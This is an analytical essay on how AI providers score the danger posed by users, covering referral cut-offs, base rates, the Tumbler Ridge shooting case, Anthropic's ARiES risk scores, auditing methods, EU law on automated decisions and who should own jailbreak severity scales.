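A single cutoff between "medium" and "high" could not work for all three decisions. Tiers would be clearer if each were named after the action it leads to, such as "read within a day" or "ban after review".

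The formula can set a very low cut-off for planned violence. If failing to stop a shooting is 1,000 times as bad as sending officers to the wrong door, the provider should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of carrying one out. Near that cut-off, it would report about a thousand harmless people for every shooter. One objection is that the formula treats the thousandth wrong referral as no worse than the first. Police who receive a thousand useless tips will probably stop following them up, and people with violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have calmed them down. These are good reasons for a higher cut-off, but the provider still has to decide how much higher.

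A wrong referral mostly hurts the user, while a miss can bring a lawsuit against the provider. A provider that counted only its own losses would therefore refer too many people once courts began to award damages for misses, and perhaps too few before then.

Staff capacity can set the cut-off for an investigators' queue, with no need to estimate probabilities. If the staff can read 200 files a week, the cut-off is the 200th-highest score that week. Because this cut-off changes every week, it would be unfair as a rule for bans and useless for measuring a trend.

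### Why 58 points is not a 58% chance

Squaring every ARiES score and dividing by 100 would turn 58 into 34 and leave the ranking unchanged. The scoring rules don't establish whether the actor's chance of doing harm is 58%, 34% or some other figure. Estimating that chance requires a record of what people with similar scores went on to do.

A wrong probability leads to wrong decisions even when the ranking is right. In the invented calibration example from the previous section, the 300 actors with 50 to 74 points had a stated 10% chance of attacking someone, but only 5% of them did. Suppose that a miss is 15 times as bad as a wrong ban, so that banning is justified above a probability of 1/16, or 6.25%. A provider that trusted the stated figure would ban all 300. Even if that stopped all 15 attackers, it would avoid harm equal to 15 × 15 = 225 wrong bans but would wrongly ban 285 actors.

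Probabilities calculated for one group may also be badly wrong for another. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a user with a given score is dangerous are the odds before scoring multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among dangerous users than among harmless ones. Suppose scores above 70 are 20 times as common among dangerous users. In a group of suspects of whom 10% are dangerous, a user who scores above 70 has a 69% chance of being dangerous. Among ordinary users, of whom 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance is 0.2%. ARiES covers only accounts banned for hacking, so even a well-calibrated version would need new probabilities before anyone applied it to other users.

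### A hundred dangerous accounts in a million

Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 0.9% of flagged accounts are dangerous, because there are so many harmless accounts that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more flags than the 90 real cases. The test is still useful because a flag raises the chance that an account is dangerous 89-fold, from 0.01% to 0.9%. Under the invented costs above, that is enough to have someone read the file but far too little for a ban. For half of the flagged accounts to be dangerous, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless accounts.

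A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If human reviewers recognize 90% of the flagged dangerous users and wrongly confirm 1% of the flagged harmless ones, 81 dangerous and about 100 harmless accounts remain, so 45% are dangerous. But a crime novelist's questions may look dangerous to a reviewer for the same reason that the classifier flagged them. If reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of the harmless accounts instead of 1%, only 7.5% of the remaining accounts are dangerous. In both cases, the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 dangerous users.

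ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, according to O'Leary, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce millions of false alarms. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or at most about one per million users. Most of the narrowing must therefore happen between the first flag and the referral. OpenAI notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, but its published standard doesn't specify how probable the harm must be.

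### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, as Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) recounts. The company had banned her account without telling the police.

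OpenAI staff debated whether to contact the police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). Edelson, a law firm seeking clients among the victims, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and some of them wanted to call the police. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended a referral. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, and no court has yet ruled on it.

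In its defense, OpenAI cited the lack of imminent planning and argued that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and their families and raise privacy concerns (The Greek Courier, 2026). These harms of over-enforcement fall under C_FP in the formula.

Whether the June decision was reasonable depends on how many other accounts looked equally alarming, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If reviewers saw 500 such accounts in a year and one of the users went on to kill people, referring all 500 would have meant 499 needless police visits. That would be worth it only if a missed attack were more than 499 times as bad as a needless visit, and many people would say that eight deaths are that much worse. But if police visits stop only one planned attack in five, the attack would have to be about 2,500 times as bad. If there were only 20 such accounts, the case for a referral would have been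 strong on almost any view of how the harms compare.

Outsiders cannot judge the file either. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about the shooting, and OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

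O'Leary's February 26 letter dates the work on OpenAI's looser referral criteria to "several months ago", which may be before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have rechecked recently closed cases against the new criteria and might have found this one in time. A provider that lowers a cut-off should always recheck such cases, because people who were just below the old cut-off may be above the new one.

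### Referrals and milder measures since the shooting

OpenAI promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts between its staff and the police, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated detection. In October 2026 it also announced several measures that do less damage when applied by mistake. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if that happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also be more careful with information the user could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs.

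This follows from the cost formula. A wrongly ended chat is an annoyance, so the company can end chats at a much lower probability of danger than it would need for a referral. OpenAI is also restricting detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks for everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking. That rule doesn't require judging who is dangerous, but it slightly hinders every historian and journalist. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on these measures in early 2027. The report would be useful for judging cut-offs only if it included how many referrals led police to a real threat and how many people later hurt someone after staff had considered referring them but didn't.

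Anthropic is less open about its rules. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two referrals within six weeks and no published threshold for either. One user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. That is a good reason to call the police, but it also meant the company was judging a threat against itself. The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported over an alleged threat to a sheriff's office now faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Providers are mostly under pressure to do more. In December 2026, a coalition of American prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against the planning of gun violence (ABC News, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026).

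### Security professionals who look like attackers

Most false alarms about hacking involve lower stakes, but there may be many more of them. A tester hired by a hospital to break into its network will ask for password-stealing code, use custom tools and try to get past antivirus software. This person would resemble a criminal on most ARiES indicators.

Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans in general are wrong. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against 11.4 million bans and reversed 42,000 of them, or 10.6% of appeals, up from about 3% a year earlier. The rate may have risen because the company made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or began to ban people for reasons that are easier to disprove. If all the reversals were correct, at least 0.4% of the bans were wrong. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who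 did, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans, but innocent people are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true figure is probably lower. These numbers cover every kind of ban, and Anthropic does not say how many of the wrongly banned users were security professionals.

Anthropic has two ways to reduce the damage to those professionals. Guru and colleagues report that its most capable models now block prohibited activity, such as writing ransomware, one request at a time, so a tester who triggers a block loses one answer instead of an account. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also lets approved defenders continue work that attackers do too.

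Verification works by lowering the base rate of criminals among the users it covers. Suppose a classifier's alarm is 20 times as common among criminals as among professionals. If 10% of unverified users who ask for attack code are criminals, an alarm raises the chance that a user is a criminal to 69%. If only 1 in 1,000 verified users is a criminal, the same alarm raises it to 2%, which justifies reading the user's file but not banning the user. The provider still has to watch verified accounts, because they are valuable to thieves. A small company or an independent researcher may also find it harder to get approval than a large security firm does, and would then be treated as 69% likely to be a criminal after an alarm for the same work.

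### From 33.5% to 56.1%

Guru and colleagues divided the year covered by the ARiES data into two six-month periods. The share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first to 56.1% in the second. Chance is a poor explanation for this rise of 22.6 percentage points. If each period had 416 of the 832 accounts, the rise would be nearly seven times its standard error of 3.4 points.

But the scores need not have changed dramatically. Suppose they follow a bell curve with the same spread in both periods. The line between low and medium risk must then be 0.43 standard deviations above the average score when 33.5% of actors are above it, and 0.15 standard deviations below the average when 56.1% are. To move from the first position to the second, the average must rise by about 0.58 standard deviations, or 8.7 points if the standard deviation is 15. Because many actors score close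 to a line near the middle of the curve, each point added to everyone's score moves about 2.6% of all actors across it.

Anthropic describes the change as a 1.7-fold increase. That multiple depends heavily on where the line happens to be, as the same shift in scores shows with two other lines:

| Position of the line | Above it in the first period | Above it in the second | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
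| Near the bottom of the scores | 90% | 97% | 1.1-fold |
| Between low and medium | 33.5% | 56.1% | 1.7-fold |
| Near the top | 1% | 4% | 4-fold |

Anthropic could also check the prediction in the bottom row. If all the scores shifted together, the share of high and critical actors should have grown by much more than a factor of 1.7, though from a tiny number. If that share didn't grow, the change was mostly in the middle of the range.

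### Five possible causes

The most alarming explanation is that the actors themselves have become more dangerous. Criminals may have learned to use AI inside the networks they break into, or more capable criminals may have started using Claude.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection could have produced the same figures. A classifier update could lower the share of serious cases by catching more beginners, or raise it by catching more intruders. Anthropic says it has updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors. If it made some of those updates during the year, they may account for part of the rise.

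Scoring only well-documented cases could also contribute to the rise. Suppose Anthropic banned 1,000 hackers in each period, and 200 were at medium risk or above both times. In the first period, 60% of those 200 and 30% of the other 800 left enough detail to score, so 120 of the 360 scored actors (33%) were at medium risk or above. In the second period, faster bans cut off many of the milder users before they had done much, so only 16% of the 800 left enough detail, compared with 80% of the 200. Now 160 of the 288 scored actors (56%) are at medium risk or above, although the banned hackers are no more dangerous than before. Only a big change in record-keeping or enforcement would produce the whole rise this way, but a smaller change could produce part of it.

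More capable models could also raise the scores. Some ARiES indicators describe the product, and Anthropic released several stronger versions of Claude during the year. The same person making the same request might have scored several points higher in March 2026 than in March 2025. That would reflect a real increase in the help available to attackers, but not a change in the attackers.

The remaining possibility is that the classifiers or the model that grades sophistication changed. In Sunkavalli's tests, replacing one version of Claude with the next moved the average essay grade by 13% of the scale. If ARiES gives up to 15 points for sophistication, a shift of that size would change the total by only about 2 points. There may have been no such shift, because Anthropic introduced ARiES after the year was over and may have graded all 832 accounts with a single version of Claude. But the classifier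 scores that count toward Impact could still date from the time of each ban.

These causes could together explain the whole rise even if each is small. If stronger models added 4 points to the average score, updated classifiers added 3 and the grader added 2, the total would be 9 points, slightly more than the actual rise.

### Anthropic's evidence for a real change

The best evidence that the actors changed is the techniques they used, because a count of techniques doesn't depend on how many points each one earns. Between the two periods, account discovery (looking for valid user accounts on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. Developing capabilities, which is mostly writing malware, fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic infers that attackers are using AI less to get into networks and more for what they do once inside.

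It is unclear whether 8.9% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. Suppose 100 of 416 actors used account discovery in the first period. A relative increase would bring the number to 109, which could easily be due to chance. A rise of 8.9 percentage points would bring it to 137, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Even the larger rise would be weaker evidence of a real change if the researchers chose these examples from 482 techniques because they had moved in the expected direction. The counts also include people who only had Claude write code for a technique, so more account discovery doesn't necessarily mean more intruders.

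Guru and colleagues call the change in techniques "subtle". The most common techniques hardly changed, the median actor used 16 in both periods, and the small share of activity in the late stages of an attack remained stable. This is hard to reconcile with a 22.6-point jump in the share of riskier actors. The steady median is some evidence against one rival explanation, that the second period's files were more detailed, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic left out more of the files with little detail.

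The report also says that the growth is concentrated among actors who used the most heavily weighted techniques, such as lateral movement. But only 54 actors used lateral movement in the whole year. If there were 416 actors in each period, and all 54 were in the second period and at medium risk or above, they would account for 13 of the 22.6 percentage points of growth. If, more plausibly, 20 were in the first period and 34 in the second, the additional 14 would account for at most 3.4 percentage points. Most of the growth must therefore come from actors who used other techniques, or from a change in the scores actors received.

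Anthropic's investigators do describe more low-skilled and moderately skilled actors using Claude in live operations, and the company's September 2026 threat report describes such attacks in detail. The actors probably did become more dangerous on average, but the tier shares can't show by how much. Anthropic's separate summary of the report is suitably cautious, describing the evidence as "consistent with" AI making attackers more of a threat. The full report goes further, stating that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. A rising share of riskier actors can't show that, because the share can rise while the number of actors falls.

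### Making two periods comparable

The first remedy is to freeze everything that affects a score: the points, the cut-offs, the instructions to the grader, the version of Claude that does the grading, the classifiers and the version of ATT&CK. To keep new products from raising the scores, raters can also award the points for model capability as if every actor had used the same reference model. A frozen rubric would eventually miss new behavior such as autonomous orchestration, so a provider should keep a current version for its investigators and use the frozen one only for trends.

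If the rules have already changed, the provider can score the old cases again. Four figures are enough to separate a change in the cases from a change in the scoring. In this invented example, the entries are shares at medium risk or above:

| | Cases from the first period | Cases from the second period |
|---|---|---|
| First period's rules and tools | 33.5% | 44.0% |
| Second period's rules and tools | 45.0% | 56.1% |

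Comparing each period's cases under that period's own rules shows a rise of 22.6 points. Each row uses the same rules throughout and shows a rise of only about 11 points, so about half of the increase comes from the change in scoring rules.

If a single rating has a standard error of 5 points, re-scoring 50 files would be enough to detect a shift of 3 points, because the average change across those files has a standard error of about 1 point. The raters should not know which period a file comes from, because someone who expects attackers to be getting worse may grade recent cases more harshly. Even with the date removed, the name of a Claude model or a recently discovered software flaw can reveal the period. An assistant can replace such details with neutral labels, then ask the raters to guess the period. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

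Re-scoring can't correct for better detection or for the choice of well-documented cases, because it starts from the files that Anthropic selected. To deal with detection, the provider can run the old classifiers on the new accounts and count only the people it would have caught a year earlier. To deal with selection, it can take a random sample of all the hackers it banned in each period and report how many files in each sample contain too little evidence to score.

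The published results should also include the average for each part of the score. If the total rose by 9 points, with 6 from Vulnerability, 2 from Impact and 1 from Threat, the products probably changed more than the people. A chart of all the scores in each period would show details that the tier shares don't, such as whether everyone moved up a little or a small group moved up a lot. If a full chart could help attackers work out the scoring rules, the provider could instead publish the share of actors above every tenth point, so readers could check whether the trend depends on one particular cutoff.

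## Auditing a danger score

Most of the tests described so far require the case files, which only the provider has. An audit lets an outsider run these tests and report the results. Country rankings have had such audits for years. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) checks composite indices at their developers' request and publishes its reports.

### An audit of a country ranking

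The Global Innovation Index ranks 139 economies using 78 indicators. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) has audited it every year for 15 years, most recently in Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*. The auditors compare the index with the research literature, check the data, test whether the index's parts fit together statistically, and review the results.

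The data checks include a rule that an economy enters the ranking only if figures exist for at least 66% of the indicators in each half of the index. The developers adopted this rule in 2016 on the JRC's advice. Before then, more than 40 economies had ranks with a 90% range of more than 20 places. In 2025, only seven did. A provider could apply a similar rule by marking user files with too little data "not enough evidence to score", as long as nobody reads that label as "harmless".

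The auditors used statistical tests to check whether each of the 78 indicators explained at least 9% of the variation in its part of the index. Only foreign investment inflows and growth in labor productivity did not. The auditors also questioned a new indicator that gives higher scores to countries with young populations. Its correlation with the whole index was −0.76, so it mostly gave points to countries that scored badly on everything else. They suggested keeping it as background information outside the core index. The developers had already removed a measure of online participation because it made up 35% of another indicator and so was counted twice.

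Finally, the auditors recalculated the ranking 5,000 times with different weights, treatments of missing data and ways of averaging. Every published rank was inside its 90% range, and for 85 economies the range was narrower than 10 places. But the range for Brunei, ranked 88th, covered 33 places. The same share of a list of 832 banned accounts would be about 200 places.

This kind of audit has limits. Lagüera González and colleagues call statistical soundness "necessary but not sufficient", and they did not test whether high-ranking countries go on to innovate more. They also assumed in their simulations that the data contain no remaining errors, which would be a bad assumption for ratings by investigators or language models. The JRC helped choose the index's weights in 2012, so it is partly auditing its own advice.

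### What an auditor of a danger score would do

An audit of a danger score would have to add rating errors and outcomes to the JRC's checks. In order, the work could look like this:

| The auditor asks for | What the auditor does with it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The written construct and intended uses | Asks staff what they do with the scores | Staff use them for a decision that is not on the list |
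| The indicator table | Traces every point in a few scores back to the logs | One fact earns points twice |
| The version history | Recalculates old scores under the rules of the time | The results differ from the scores on file |
| A sample of cases | Has new raters score them blind | Many cases change tier |
| The uncertainty analysis | Repeats it with options the provider left out | Ranks move far outside the published ranges |
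| The outcome tests | Checks that the provider locked the ratings and chose the outcome before searching | Staff searched harder for the victims of high scorers |
| Error rates by group | Compares users by language, region and profession | Harmless people in one group score higher |

The version history should give the date and reason for every change to the points, cut-offs, classifiers and grading model. It should also record each time someone overrode a score by hand. If the provider has retired the model that graded skill in March, nobody can repeat the March grades. The provider should store the model's original answers so that an auditor can at least check the arithmetic.

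The auditor should choose the sample for the blind re-scoring, drawing from all banned accounts, including those the provider left out for lack of detail. Picking extra cases near a cut-off makes sense because errors matter most there, but the auditor then has to weight the results to correct for it. Suppose 200 of 832 accounts are within five points of a cut-off. The auditor re-scores 50 of those and 50 of the other 632, and 15 of the first 50 and one of the second 50 change tier. That is 16% of the sample, but the estimate for the whole list is (200 × 0.30 + 632 × 0.02)/832, or about 9%.

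### Error rates by language, region and profession

A score can be accurate on average and still be unfair to particular groups. A model may misclassify slang in a language it handles less well. Intelligence partners may know more about some regions than others. Security testers can look like criminals.

To measure false alarms, the auditor needs people in each group who are almost certainly harmless, such as verified security professionals or users who won their appeals. The samples have to be large. If the score puts 4% of harmless English speakers and 8% of harmless Russian speakers above a cut-off, the auditor needs about 550 harmless people from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A provider may not have that many known harmless users who speak a less common language.

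Translating the same case files takes less work. Scoring 50 files in both languages is enough to detect a 3-point shift, under the same assumptions as for re-scoring old cases. This test isolates the effect of language, but translation loses some of the slang and writing habits that may cause the errors.

Even when a score has the same error rates in every group, being flagged can mean different things in different groups, because base rates differ. Suppose a cut-off catches 80% of dangerous users and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in every region. In a region where 20% of scored users are dangerous, 67% of flagged users are dangerous, but where only 5% are dangerous, that share falls to 30%. An auditor should report both the error rates and the share of flagged users who are dangerous, because someone deciding whether to ban a flagged user needs that share, while a harmless user has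 more reason to care about the error rates.

### Confidential files and publishable results

Case files contain private conversations, data stolen from victims, tips from intelligence partners and clues to how the provider detects misuse. An auditor cannot publish that material, and partners may forbid the provider to share some of it at all. So auditors usually work on the provider's own systems under a confidentiality agreement.

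The terms of that agreement affect what the auditor can publish. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object to the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic require of outsiders who report weapons-related jailbreaks through their reward programs. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing even fixed flaws without the company's consent, though its newer program for cyber jailbreaks requires no such agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and inform governments. A similar audit contract would protect the files while letting the auditor publish an embarrassing error rate without the company's permission.

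A provider could safely publish much more than Anthropic has so far. The distribution of scores and a table of how often raters agreed reveal nothing about how to get a lower score. The spread of each part and the correlations between parts are also fairly harmless, and they let outsiders calculate each part's effective importance. For example, suppose Threat, Vulnerability and Impact have standard deviations of 7, 4 and 6 points. The correlation is 0.1 between Threat and Vulnerability, 0.3 between Threat and Impact, and 0.2 between Vulnerability and Impact. Those six numbers are enough to show that Threat alone explains 60% of the variance in the total, Impact 56% and Vulnerability 25%. (The shares overlap because the parts are correlated.)

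Publishing anonymized component scores would be even more useful. If the provider released three numbers per account, without dates, techniques or names, outsiders could try other weights, a geometric mean or different cut-offs. Someone might still recognize a famous case by its scores, so the provider should round each component to the nearest five points and withhold any combination that only one account has. Rounding adds an error of about 2.5 points to a typical total, which is less than the likely rating error.

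### When actors know what counts

A public scoring guide loses accuracy as actors learn to hide what earns points. The most careful actors are probably the most likely to adapt, so the score would get worse at finding the people it is most important to find. Some indicators hold up better than others. People can easily change how they describe their aims, but it is harder to hide the help they got, because the provider's own model supplied it.

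An auditor can check whether malicious users are adapting to the score by keeping a few indicators unpublished. If the published indicators fall after publication while the unpublished ones stay level, users are probably hiding the behavior that the published ones measure.

Keeping the scoring rules secret also makes mistakes harder to correct, because harmless users cannot dispute rules they don't know and outside researchers cannot find the flaws in them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want developers to publish their criteria for severe jailbreaks in enough detail for an expert to apply them. This argument is weaker for scores given to people, because a malicious user wants a low score and can use the published criteria to get one, while a researcher who reports a jailbreak usually wants a high rating.

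A developer could reasonably publish what the score is meant to measure, its uses, the indicators' names and the error rates, and show the exact points and detection signals only to auditors. Anthropic's description of ARiES already names the main indicators, so adding error rates would give attackers little new information.

### European law on scores about people

In the European Union, a person given a danger score may have a legal right to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on someone or affect them "similarly significantly". Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent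 exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The leading case on scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in 2023 and known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret and argued that lenders made the decisions.

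The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision maker and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the ruling relied on a factual finding that a low score almost always led to refusal. A score that decision makers often disregard might therefore fall outside Article 22.

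The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of 2025 (C-203/22) concerns what the explanation must contain. A phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy, although the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her showed very good credit. The CJEU held that she had a right to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her. A complex formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough, but it may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

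Explaining a danger score in that way could show an attacker what to hide. The judgment partly addresses this problem by requiring a company that objects to disclosing trade secrets or other people's data to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person can see. The court did not rule on information that would help someone avoid detection, so it is unsettled whether the same procedure would apply to it.

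### Whether a danger score is covered

A provider's danger score would have to meet several conditions to fall under Article 22:

| Condition | Fairly clear case | Unsettled case |
|---|---|---|
| The score concerns an identifiable person protected by the GDPR | One person in France uses the account | Several members of an unidentified group share it |
| The result affects that person significantly | A developer loses access to a tool their business depends on | A casual user loses one of several similar chatbots |
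| The decision is solely automated | Software bans everyone above 80 points | Staff decide but nearly always follow the score |

ARiES, as Anthropic describes it, probably does not meet them, because investigators' judgment is part of the score and the published scores describe accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Automatic bans above a cut-off would be much more likely to meet them.

The SCHUFA ruling is hardest to apply when a provider's own staff follow the score. In that case, one company calculated the score and another relied on it, and the court wanted to close the gap in protection between them. That reasoning may not apply to a single company whose reviewers can explain both the score and the decision based on it. Sending a score to the police looks more like the SCHUFA case, because a separate body would act on it, though other EU rules govern how the police handle data.

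If reviewers ban nearly everyone with a high score, they may be deferring to the score or reaching the same conclusion independently. An auditor could test this by having the provider hide the score from reviewers in a random half of cases. If reviewers make the same decisions without it, the score is probably not decisive.

Even an automatic ban might be lawful under one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the GDPR's preamble, a law could authorize automated decisions to ensure "the security and reliability of a service", but a provider would need to point to such a law. The provider could also argue that banning attackers is necessary for its contract with users. Article 22 is stricter about decisions that use political opinions, religious beliefs or health data, which a provider could easily encounter when scoring propaganda or threats of violence.

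If a law authorized the scoring, the SCHUFA judgment would require safeguards such as sound statistical methods, steps to minimize errors and protection against discrimination. The blind re-scoring and the comparison of groups would be good evidence that a provider has met those requirements.

Article 22 may change under amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, the proposal would move away from the general ban on automated decisions. The digital rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but that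 talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own.

### Who should own the scale

An auditor can check whether a provider follows its own scale, but the provider can still rewrite the scale. That makes the scale less credible, so Resilient Cyber wants an independent owner for the jailbreak scale CJS. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers have a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is, because they like to boast that their models withstand outside testing. Gleave's organization tests models for several developers, and in its experience they listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are.

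A company's incentives are more mixed when it scores people. High scores make it look vigilant and support its warnings about misuse. But if someone it never reported carries out an attack, a high score in that person's file would help the victims' lawyers. The company could therefore be tempted to publish alarming averages while keeping scores low for individuals it decides not to act against.

The main reply is that the companies have the cases and know the products. Resilient Cyber accepts that AI developers are a sensible starting point for a jailbreak scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS, but they want independent experts to hear appeals and eventually an outside organization to do the grading. OWASP, the non-profit that Resilient Cyber favors as an owner, is already developing a score for weaknesses in AI systems. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and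 Microsoft, so moving a scale there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

A government could also own the score. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency assess how severe jailbreaks are. These agencies could draw on secret intelligence and have no product to protect. But rating people is more sensitive than rating jailbreaks, because a security agency that defined "dangerous user" could stretch the definition to include protesters or journalists.

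An independent owner does not guarantee openness either. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, has not published the data behind its formula. A developer can keep control of a score while someone else checks it, as with the Global Innovation Index. For danger scores, an outside body could own the definitions and the reporting format and choose the auditors, while each provider sets its own points. Common definitions would help avoid what Resilient Cyber considers the worst outcome, a separate and incompatible scale at every company. With separate points, a leak at one provider would not expose the scoring rules of all the others.
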